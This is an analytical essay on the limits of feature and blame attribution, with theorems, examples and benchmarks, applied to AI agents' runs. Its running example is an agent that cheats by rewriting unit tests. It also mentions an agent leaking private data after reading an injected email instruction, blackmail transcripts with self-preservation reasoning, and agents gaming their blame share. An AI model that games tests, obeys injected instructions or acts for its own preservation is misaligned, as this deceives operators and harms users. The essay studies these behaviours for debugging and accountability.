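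Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a rich enough class of possible models, no test based only on a complete and linear attribution beats random guessing at inferring how a model responds when a feature changes.

### The theorem

An analyst wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value. For example, the score might rise or stay flat. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models that behave in one of these ways and $\mathcal F_1$ the set that behave in the other. A test $h$ reads the attribution $\Phi(f)$ of a model $f$ and returns the probability of deciding that $f$ belongs to $\mathcal F_1$. Its specificity and sensitivity are

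$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

The test's specificity is its lowest probability of correctly classifying a model in $\mathcal F_0$, and its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for $\mathcal F_1$. This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom of the same name.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that when a score is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's share depends only on its own function, which follows from the linearity and dummy axioms. Integrated Gradients qualifies, as does the interventional form of SHAP, the best-known software for computing Shapley values. For any such method and any test,

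$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

Someone who ignores the model and chooses $\mathcal F_1$ with probability $\tau$ already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take every value in some interval around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that interval that are more than $\delta$ away.
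- For each local behaviour in question, the class of models contains every function that behaves that way within $\delta$ and is made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

A ReLU unit is a standard network component whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A large enough network of these units can represent any function made of linear pieces.

### How the construction works

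Suppose a prompt gives an agent a 60-minute time limit, the baseline limit is 10 minutes, and a developer wants to know what would happen if the limit were between 50 and 70 minutes. The table shows the chance of cheating for three agents, which changes linearly between the values shown.

| Agent | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | Share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
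| Cheats more with more time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Does not respond | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cheats less with more time | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Completeness makes the share $0.3-0.1=0.2$ for all three agents, because the stretch between 10 and 50 minutes offsets the differences between them. The share can also change when behaviour between 50 and 70 minutes stays the same. For example, if the last agent's chance of cheating at 10 minutes were 0.5 instead of 0.1, its share would be −0.2.

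Bilodeau and colleagues do the same for any number of features by summing one such function per feature, because linearity lets them set each share separately. If the baseline is a distribution, they choose the slope outside the neighbourhood so that the average over the baseline gives the share they want. The inequality follows because a test given the same attribution for a member of $\mathcal F_0$ and a member of $\mathcal F_1$ must return $\mathcal F_1$ with the same probability $r$ for both. Its sensitivity is at most $r$ and its specificity at most $1-r$.

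The gradient at 60 minutes would distinguish the three agents. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer to such questions in a small enough neighbourhood, whereas complete and linear methods fail even there, because the model's behaviour at a distant baseline still affects the shares.

### Simple functions and trained networks

A test that fails for some contrived model might still work for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple functions $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the share at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope there. They report that the signs disagree between a quarter and half of the time if the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

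When $n=2$ and the baseline $X$ averages zero, with an average $X^2$ of 0.75, the slope is $2a-1$ and the share is $0.25a-1$. Their signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the published statement omits this condition. A fixed baseline of 0.9 meets the stated condition, since $X^2$ is then 0.81, but the signs disagree only about 1 per cent of the time. A share is a much better guide to local behaviour when the baseline is close to the input.

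Their experiments used five tabular datasets, on subjects from wine to credit approval, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether an attribution could predict which direction would raise the output, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. They also tested whether it could identify features to which the output was unusually responsive, which might reveal that a model relies on a watermark on an X-ray.

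SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. On tabular data, gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better. On image data, every method was close to guessing, so those results are not evidence against completeness in particular. Each image feature was a single pixel, which may have had too little effect for any method to detect.

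### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a conflict between completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A method has this property if, in any region where the model is linear, its attributions depend only on the model's weights and constant term there, not on the input's position. Gradients satisfy weak dependence, but attributions that sum to the score minus its baseline value generally can't, because the score varies within the region while the attributions would have to stay the same.

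Their example is a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both variables are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ shares of 10 and 6 at the input $(4,4)$, 4 and 4 at $(2,2)$, and 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5,1.5)$. The output is three times as responsive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three inputs, but $x_1$ gets the larger share only at $(4,4)$.

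Srinivas and Fleuret state the conflict for a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that the score be recoverable from the attribution and the input. A linear function of $D$ variables has $D$ weights and a constant, so $D$ shares cannot encode all $D+1$ numbers. This ignores tricks such as interleaving the digits of two numbers to store them as one, which nobody would accept as an explanation.

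Their solution also gives shares to the constants inside the network. For $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the whole score of 1 goes to the constant at the front of the formula and nothing goes to $x$. The shares sum to the score without needing a baseline, and the zero for $x$ correctly indicates that a small change in $x$ would have no effect. A developer who can edit only the prompt has little use for shares assigned to the model's constants, but can report each passage's share alongside the effect of deleting it, rather than combining everything into one list.

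### Which parts apply to an agent's run

The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously, but a passage in a prompt is usually either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values, but such a passage has only two. If the passage is the only player, completeness makes its share equal to the effect of deleting it, which is what the developer wants to know. With several players, a complete and linear method can still answer that question for one of them. For instance, adding B first and A last gives A a share equal to the effect of deleting A from the full prompt.

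The theorem as stated is therefore false for players that can only be present or absent. For the Shapley value, its conclusion still holds when there are two or more such players. The example of two agents with identical shares but opposite responses to deleting passage A proves this, provided that both kinds of agent are possible.

*Impossibility Theorems* gives a motivating example of this kind, in which researchers studying cancer trials used Shapley values to find out which eligibility criteria mattered. They concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survived. The proof for continuous inputs does not cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped. But the conclusion is still unsafe, because a criterion can have opposite effects that cancel in the average, as passage C's did.

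Shares based on deletion cannot determine how an agent would respond to a reworded passage, because they use only prompts in which each passage appears as written or not at all. Two agents could respond identically to all those prompts but oppositely to a rewritten passage B, and any method of computing shares from those prompts would give both agents the same shares. This argument assumes only that such agents can exist and does not depend on continuity.

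Random outputs do not fix the problem with the shares either. The chance of cheating is a fixed function of the prompt, and in the time-limit example a Shapley estimate would use only rollouts at 10 and 60 minutes, which have the same distribution of outcomes for all three agents. The theorem's second assumption does fail for a single replayed run, because the run's score is 0 or 1 and so jumps instead of following straight lines.

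That assumption is hard to check when the score is a probability. The chance that a run ends in cheating depends on thousands of tokens and on the environment's responses, and knowing what a ReLU network can represent is not enough to determine which patterns that chance can follow. Training also makes some patterns far more likely than others. If agents almost always cheated more under tighter deadlines, a developer who knew this could predict the effect of a deadline whether or not the theorem applied. The experiments suggest that training does not make the shares informative for small networks, but extending this result to language-model agents relies on an analogy.

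Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients was not complete in practice on the OLMoE model, so the theorem does not prove that it fails there. But incompleteness is no reason to expect the method to succeed. Its attributions did help to predict the effect of deleting tokens, but deletion is a large change towards the baseline. A method can predict the effect of deletion well and still be no help in predicting the effect of a small change or a new wording.

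### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For each of the two agents with identical shares, the developer can delete passage A and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the passage. The original agent's drop from 0.3 to 0.1 equals two standard errors with about 30 rollouts per prompt, and the other agent's rise to 0.425 does so with about 116. Computing the Shapley shares already requires running these prompts, but the shares alone don't show the effect of deleting passage A.

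They also prove a guarantee for a broader question, which is whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ when $p$ features vary together. Suppose that it is otherwise zero or below, and that it never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the features. The analyst tries $n$ random inputs and reports an effect if any of them gives a positive output. This produces no false alarms, and according to the paper it finds a real effect with probability

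$$1-\Bigl[1-\Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{p}\Bigr]^{n}.$$

With ten features, a 5 per cent change in their values, a 1 per cent change in the output and $L=1$, about 20,000 evaluations give a 90 per cent chance of success. The evaluations needed grow exponentially with the number of features, so the formula requires over 200 million for twenty features.

The formula also underestimates the number of evaluations needed in the worst case, because it assumes that the largest effect lies well inside the range tested. If the largest effect occurs where every feature is at the edge of its range, only half as much of each feature's range is close enough to reveal it. The ten-feature example then needs about 22 million evaluations. An analyst can cover that case with few extra evaluations by also testing the extremes.

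For an agent, each evaluation is itself an estimate from many rollouts. Precision to one percentage point can take about 19,000 rollouts per prompt, so even 20,000 evaluations would require some 380 million. Narrower questions need far fewer. Deleting each of 20 passages in turn and measuring the effect to within five percentage points takes 21 prompts and about 16,000 rollouts in total. Testing a single passage takes about 1,500. If the question concerns a late step, the rollouts can start from a saved copy of the run and are much shorter.

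When an agent has cheated and its transcript runs to hundreds of steps, an investigator often doesn't know which changes to try. Attribution shares may help to produce a list of candidates, as long as the investigator tests them directly before acting on them.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Even a direct measurement describes only the model that the analyst ran. When two features carry nearly the same information, a retrained model may be just as accurate but rely on the other one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. They define these terms as follows:

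- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class, for example models trained from different random seeds.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with shares that add up.

The proof starts with two models in the class that rank features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders, which the paper calls the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ above $k$ for both models. But $k$ is more important in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

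Stated this way, the theorem is little more than the observation that one list cannot match two lists that disagree. How much it matters depends on how often models disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that models must disagree if swapping the two features leaves the data's distribution unchanged and the class of models allows the swap. For any model that favours $j$, there is then an equally accurate one that favours $k$.

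In a dataset on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between 50 retrained models. Two others, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2 per cent, because one was clearly more important. For correlated features to swap often, they must also matter about equally. In a simulation of lending, such instability meant that 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

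An attribution method can be both complete and linear, as the Shapley value is. Caraker and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties can't coexist. Both papers prove impossibility theorems, but the theorems have little else in common. Bilodeau and colleagues hold the attribution fixed and vary the model's behaviour, while Caraker and colleagues consider models whose attributions differ.

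The proposed remedy is to train many models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This gives up completeness to gain stability. For the tumour measurements, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 45 to 30 per cent. With 50 models the rate was zero, but only 50 models existed, so the same average was probably being compared with itself. Reducing the rate for this pair to 5 per cent would take about 120 models, according to the paper's formula.

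Averaging over retrained models also makes the ranking describe the training procedure rather than any one model. If half of the models rely on income and half on debt, the two features tie, which is misleading for a deployed model that relies on income.

### Correlated steps in a run

The steps of an agent's run are often strongly correlated. In the running example, the agent never rewrites the tests without inspecting them. The theorem still doesn't apply to these steps, because an investigator usually asks about one fixed agent. There is no retrained model that could differ from it, and the investigator can separate the steps' effects by forcing one step and resampling the rest. The symmetry argument fails too, because swapping an inspection with the cheating it made possible would produce a run that could never occur.

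Passages in a prompt are more likely to meet the premises. If a deadline and a mention of editable tests always appeared together during training, the data would not determine which one the agent should respond to, so two versions of the agent might respond to different ones. A developer who wants a ranking that still applies to next month's version would then face the theorem's conflict. Training 25 copies of a large model to average over would be prohibitively expensive.

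The evidence for language models is limited. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify film reviews, and ranked the words in each neighbouring pair by their attention weights. The ranking was unstable across the five runs for 14.5 per cent of pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this result preliminary because attention weights are not Shapley values and their groups of correlated features have no clear counterpart among the words of a sentence.

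The four-line argument applies to a single agent if runs take the place of models, and it then requires no correlation. The unlocked file outranks the agent's last decision in the run where the agent cheated (0.375 against 0.25), but not in a run where it left the tests alone (0.375 against −0.75), so no single ranking by size is faithful to both runs. Averaging the sizes over all runs gives 0.3 for the state of the file, 0.15 for the last decision and 0.12 for the decision to inspect. That ranking is useful to someone who wants to reduce cheating in general, but it puts the file above the last decision even for the run where that decision prevented the cheating.

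## Why no rule for blame in sequential decisions has every desirable property

The operator of a team of agents may use an attribution to decide which of them to penalise, retrain or replace. The agents may then change their behaviour to reduce their share of the blame, so a badly chosen rule for dividing blame could make the team perform worse. To prevent this, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proposed the condition that an agent should never get more blame for a change that improves the team's result. They proved that no rule can satisfy this condition together with completeness, symmetry and dummy.

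### Dividing a shortfall

In their setting, $n$ agents act over time and share a reward. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each of its actions in every situation. The score $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. If $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy, the amount to divide is the shortfall

$$\Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi).$$

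For a group $S$, let $\Delta_S$ be the most that its members could add to the score by changing their policies together while the other agents kept theirs. The baseline is therefore the best available behaviour, not the absence of an agent. A rule assigns each agent $i$ an amount of blame $\beta_i\ge 0$, and may have some of these properties:

- *Completeness*, which the paper calls efficiency: $\sum_i\beta_i=\Delta$.
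- *Validity*: $\sum_i\beta_i\le\Delta$, so the total blame never exceeds the shortfall.
- *Rationality*: $\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\le\Delta_S$ for every group $S$, so no group gets more blame than it could have put right by itself.
- *Symmetry*: if $\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}=\Delta_{S\cup\{j\}}$ for every group $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\beta_i=\beta_j$.
- *Dummy*, which the paper calls invariance: if $\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}=\Delta_S$ for every $S$, then $\beta_i=0$.
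- *Contribution monotonicity*: if $\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_S$ is at least as large in one case as in another for every $S$, agent $i$ gets at least as much blame in the first case.
- *Performance monotonicity*: if agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi'_i$ while the others keep theirs, and the score does not fall, then its blame does not rise.

Contribution monotonicity conflicts with performance monotonicity because the first concerns what an agent could add to each group, while the second concerns what the team actually achieves.

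### The counterexample

Two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2 at the same moment, and then the task ends. The table gives their shared reward.

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents take action 0. The reward is 0 and the best possible reward is 2, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed all of it by taking action 2 instead. Symmetry therefore requires equal blame, and by completeness each agent's blame is 1.

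Now suppose agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 still takes action 0. The reward is 0.9 and the shortfall is 1.1. Agent 2 can't improve on this alone, because all its actions give 0.9, and it adds nothing to what agent 1 could achieve alone. Under the dummy axiom, agent 2 therefore gets no blame, and under completeness, agent 1 gets the whole 1.1.

Agent 1 raised the reward from 0 to 0.9 by switching from action 0 to action 1, but its blame also rose from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

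The rise in agent 1's blame has a plausible explanation. When both agents take action 0, either could have prevented the large loss, so they share the blame for it. Action 1 makes the loss smaller but leaves agent 2 unable to reduce it further, so agent 1 alone is responsible for what remains.

The proof does not need symmetry. The rewards are the same when the agents' roles are reversed, so if agent 2 switches to action 1 while agent 1 stays with action 0, completeness and dummy give agent 2 a blame of 1.1. Performance monotonicity then requires each agent's blame to be at least 1.1 when both take action 0. Their total blame is then at least 2.2, which is more than the shortfall of 2. Therefore no rule can satisfy completeness, dummy and performance monotonicity together, even if it treats the agents unequally.

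### What each rule gives up

The Shapley value, with $\Delta_S$ as the score of each group $S$, violates performance monotonicity. It is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, and it produces exactly the shares in the proof.

The *marginal contribution* rule violates completeness. It sets $\beta_i=\Delta_i$, the best score that agent $i$ could have reached given the others' policies, minus the actual score. The best score does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so if agent $i$ improves the actual score, its blame falls by the same amount. But when both agents take action 0, each gets a blame of 2, and the total is twice the shortfall.

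Dividing the shortfall equally gives up only the dummy property, which none of the five rules in the paper does. Each agent's blame is then $\Delta/n$, which falls whenever the team does better. But in the second case, agent 2 gets 0.55 of the blame for a loss it could do nothing about.

The *Banzhaf index*, the equal-weight average called the Banzhaf value earlier, equals the Shapley value when there are two agents. With more agents, it generally loses completeness and still lacks performance monotonicity.

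*Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without violating rationality. Often, several assignments do this equally well. When both agents take action 0, for example, the rule allows any division of the total blame of 2, so it guarantees symmetry only if the analyst breaks ties evenly.

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed the last rule, *average participation*, as a compromise. An agent is pivotal if it could add something to at least one group. The rule divides each group's possible improvement $\Delta_S$ equally among the pivotal agents in the group, then averages over all groups. If $p(S)$ is the number of pivotal agents in $S$, a pivotal agent gets

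$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}}{p(S)+1},$$

and other agents get nothing. The total is the average of $\Delta_S$ over all non-empty groups, which is at most $\Delta$.

| Rule | Blame when both take 0 | Blame when agent 1 takes 1 | Given up, of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 | Performance monotonicity |
| Marginal contribution | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 | Completeness |
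| Equal division | 1 and 1 | 0.55 and 0.55 | Dummy |
| Banzhaf index | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 | Completeness and performance monotonicity |
| Max-efficient rationality | Any division of 2 | 1.1 and 0 | All except dummy |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 | Completeness, and part of performance monotonicity |

Average participation guarantees performance monotonicity only when the change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal. It still satisfies the property in the table, but it fails if every 0.9 in the game is replaced with 0.3. Agent 1's switch then increases the agent's blame from 1 to 1.13, even though it raises the reward from 0 to 0.3.

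### Tests in two simulations

In the first simulation, one agent moves across a grid towards a goal, and some squares carry heavy penalties. A second agent can override any move for a small penalty. It decides when to intervene using a model of how often the first agent moves optimally, and Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the model's accuracy. The team does best when the model is correct, so a rule with performance monotonicity must blame the second agent least in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

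Max-efficient rationality also passed, but only because of how the researchers broke ties. They always chose the solution that gave the second agent the most blame. With two agents, that blame equals the second agent's marginal contribution. In the counterexample, the same choice would at first give agent 2 all 2 units of blame, and agent 1's blame would rise from 0 to 1.1 when agent 1 improved the reward.

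In the second simulation, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level, and all of them always choose the upper one. They count for 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the team earns its reward if the agents on the lower level have enough points between them. The four versions require 1, 7, 9 and 10 points, so success takes at least one, two, three or four agents. These numbers determine how much blame each rule assigns in total, as a percentage of the shortfall:

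| Fewest agents needed | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 125 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 7 |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent the entire loss when any one of them could have prevented it, and assigns no blame when preventing it takes two. The Banzhaf index assigns too much blame in the second version and too little in the others. Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but in the last version only one of the fifteen groups could have succeeded, so it assigns a fifteenth of the loss, or about 7 per cent, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the team had done well.

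### When the policies are uncertain

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records of their behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a condition named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method for estimating blame is *Blackstone-consistent* with a rule if it never assigns an agent more blame than the rule would assign with the policies known.

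Suppose an investigator of the two-agent game knows that agent 2 took action 0, but not whether agent 1 took 0 or 1. The investigator could assume whichever plausible policies give the highest score, here that agent 1 took action 1, and compute the Shapley value. This gives agent 1 a blame of 1.1 and agent 2 none. The total blame can't exceed the true shortfall, but if agent 1 took action 0, its correct blame was 1 and the investigator has blamed it too much.

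To be Blackstone-consistent, the investigator assigns each agent its lowest blame across all the plausible policies, which is 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. Neither figure can be too high, but if both agents took action 0, half the shortfall goes unassigned.

The simulations showed the same trade-off. Shapley values based on a single best estimate of the policies typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as the uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less blame in total, and in the second simulation it took about 92 seconds to compute instead of 2. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame once the policies were even slightly uncertain.

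Among the Blackstone-consistent versions, average participation stayed closest to the figures it gives when the policies are known, partly because it assigns little blame to begin with. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a rule that assigned no blame would be perfectly robust to uncertainty, but they warn that too little blame weakens the incentive to behave well.

### From agents to steps

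The decisions within one agent's run can also be the players. In the running example, with both passages in the prompt, suppose the operator loses 1 unit each time the agent cheats, so the expected loss is 0.3. Never inspecting the test file at step 1 would prevent the whole loss, and so would never rewriting the tests at step 3. The Shapley value therefore assigns 0.15 to each decision.

The properties don't conflict in this small system. Either decision can always prevent the whole loss, so each gets half of it, and any change that reduces the loss also reduces both shares. The theorem only rules out a method that has all the properties in *every* system.

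Adding an option can raise a step's blame even when the loss falls. Suppose the agent can also give up at step 1, which gives the operator a loss of 0.2 and leaves nothing to decide at step 3. If the agent always gives up, the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2. But step 1's blame rises from 0.15 to 0.2, because step 3 can no longer affect the loss and step 1 is blamed for all of it.

To apply the theorem this way, an analyst must treat a step as a rule for acting in each situation, not just as the action in the log. The analyst must also be able to change one rule without changing the others. Software that overrides an action can do this, but retraining usually can't, because the same network produces every step. The shortfall depends on the best policy available, which nobody can compute for a task like repairing software. The analyst can use a short list of realistic alternatives instead, but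 the conflict remains if the list contains options like those in the example. The theorem fits sentences of reasoning less well, since it is hard to say what the best sentence would have been.

Teams of language-model agents fit the 2021 setting better, because an operator can change one agent's prompt or model without changing the others. That setting assumes that every agent sees the full situation, whereas a language-model agent sees only its own context. This difference makes the shares of blame harder to compute, but the theorem still applies because it holds for any class of systems that includes the two-agent game.

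Assigning blame for a single run instead of for expected reward doesn't avoid the conflict either. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) describes the 2021 result as forward-looking, since it concerns the expected results of agents' policies, and contrasts it with responsibility for one particular run. But the counterexample contains no randomness, so its expected reward is the same as the reward of its only possible run. A rule for single runs that compares each agent with its best alternative therefore faces the same conflict. When Triantafyllou and colleagues later divided the effect of a clinician's decision in the sepsis case, they required the agents' shares to satisfy completeness, dummy, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, but not performance monotonicity.

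Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a different impossibility theorem, for teams of people and AI agents. They also require responsibility to be fully allocated, but they limit each agent's share by its ability to predict the outcome. Under their theorem, no rule can meet these two conditions and two others once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. In the 2021 theorem, blame depends only on results, not on foresight.

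### Explanation or incentive

The rise in step 1's blame from 0.15 to 0.2 is correct as an explanation, for the same reason as agent 1's rise in the two-agent game. A reader who compares the two figures without the total losses might conclude that the agent's first decision got worse, but the analyst can prevent this by reporting the total loss next to the shares. To satisfy performance monotonicity, the analyst would have to blame step 3 for something it could not affect or leave part of the loss unexplained.

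The same rise is harmful if the agent learns to reduce its blame. At step 1, the agent would then receive less blame for inspecting the file (0.15) than for giving up, even though inspecting is worse for the operator.

Some proposed agents would face this choice. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies agents that weigh their expected reward against their responsibility for a bad outcome. In its example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Even if both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so a 0.12 chance of a crash was unavoidable. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to split the remaining 0.88, assigning 0.64 to the first vehicle and 0.24 to the second because the first was better able to stop.

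This rule is the same as the Shapley value in the 2021 paper, with the probability of a crash as the loss, so it also lacks performance monotonicity. If the rewards of 0, 0.9 and 2 in the counterexample become crash probabilities of 1, 0.55 and 0, an agent's responsibility rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when it reduces the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.55.

Mu and Najib state a monotonicity property for outcomes, which requires an agent's responsibility for a broad outcome to be at least as great as its responsibility for a narrower outcome within it. The Shapley value violates even this property. If both vehicles choose not to brake, the first has a responsibility of 1/2 for the outcome "neither vehicle chose to brake" but none for the broader outcome "the second vehicle chose not to brake".

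An operator can use one set of numbers to explain a loss and another to set penalties. Marginal contributions may not add up to the loss, but penalties don't have to, so marginal contribution is a reasonable basis for them. Some developers already use a similar measure. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, presents its training credit as an approximation of the Shapley value but computes it by removing one agent at a time.

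Performance monotonicity can also weaken incentives. If a change of policy leaves the score the same, the condition applies in both directions, so the agent's blame must also stay the same. In the second simulation, when success takes all four agents, an agent that moves to the lower level alone doesn't change the score. The Shapley value would cut its blame from a quarter of the shortfall to zero, because only the other three now prevent success. This reduction would encourage agents to cooperate first, but performance monotonicity rules it out. A better condition would apply only when the score strictly improves. The counterexample still works against this weaker version, since agent 1 raised the reward from 0 to 0.9.

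Either version assigns blame sensibly only if the score measures the right thing. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, and the other obeyed the traffic laws but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A rule based only on results puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. Similarly, if an operator scored the software agent by whether its tests passed, the agent could cheat by rewriting the tests, which would improve its score. Performance monotonicity would then forbid increasing the blame for that step.

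## How current methods for agents measure up

CAGE, llmSHAP and *Thought Anchors* divide credit among pieces of text or reasoning. Other recent methods divide it among the parts of an agent's run, such as messages, tool results or whole agents. Their developers mostly wanted to debug or train agents, and few checked whether their methods satisfy the axioms, but the reader can usually tell from the formulas.

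### Explaining one action from its history

The method of Qian and colleagues reveals a recorded history one component at a time, in order, and credits each component with the resulting rise in the log-probability of the action. The players are user messages, thoughts, tool calls, tool results and memories, and the baseline is a history containing only the first component. The method works whether or not the run failed, so it can also explain actions like the unrequested refund, which a search for failures would miss.

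Qian and colleagues do not discuss completeness, but their gains satisfy it because they form a telescoping sum:

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} g_i=\log P(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_n)-\log P(a\mid C_1).$$

The dummy axiom holds too, since a component that never changes the probability gets no credit. Symmetry fails because, when either of two messages could trigger the action, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit.

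One of their test cases shows that the method can give more credit to the step that passed information on than to the step that introduced it. A logistics agent has instructions to change a parcel's delivery point when the weather makes delivery risky. A user reports a heavy rainstorm, and the agent updates its memory to record heavy rain and high risk, then switches the delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory step received the highest score, although the memory changed only because of the user's report. The score measures how likely the agent was to write the action *next*, and what came next after the report was the memory update. If the score instead measured the chance that the agent would eventually switch the delivery, the report would probably get most of the credit.

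The method's second stage scores each sentence inside an influential component as the action's log-probability given the sentence alone minus its log-probability given everything else. This score can violate sensitivity as well as dummy. Suppose the action is likely only given both a sentence and the rest of the history, and either one alone gives the same low probability. Deleting the sentence would then make the action far less likely, but the sentence scores zero.

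Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair, and the method gave its highest score to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had been worth the money. In another, the agent leaked private data after reading an email containing a malicious instruction, and the tool result with that email scored highest.

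To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-scoring sentence was one of these in 15 of 16 cases (94 per cent), against 13 (81 per cent) for simple deletion, a difference of only two cases. The annotators judged by reading, which can mislead, as the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail transcripts did.

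### A benchmark with one labelled cause

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* tests a version of the same method on 1,351 runs from three collections of agent tests. The agent did what the user wanted in 409 runs, did something unsafe in 532 and refused in 410. Average run length ranges from 6.6 components for ordinary tasks to 21.7 for unsafe actions in one collection, and the longest run has 97. The labelled cause is usually close to the action, with an average distance of 2.4 to 3.9 components depending on the type of run and a maximum of 23.

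For each run, a language model labelled the behaviour to explain and exactly one earlier component as the root cause. For some unsafe actions it also listed intermediate components. A program checked the order of events, a language-model reviewer checked whether the labels made sense, and a further round of annotation repaired those that failed. The paper lists human review among its contributions, but it describes only these automatic checks. The procedure also includes no reruns without the labelled cause, so the labels are a model's judgement of the cause rather than a measurement of its effect.

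The choice of players also affects the attribution. The benchmark treats a tool call and its result as one component. In the running example, this would merge the agent's decision to inspect the test file with the discovery that the file was unlocked. The combined share would be 0.45, of which the environment contributed 0.375.

The benchmark compares the incremental method with leave-one-out, which deletes one component and measures the fall in the action's average log-probability per token. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column gives the success rate of a rule that always picks the component just before the action, calculated from the number of runs in which that component is the labelled cause.

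| Behaviour | Runs scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the previous component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done as asked | 409 | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% | 36% |
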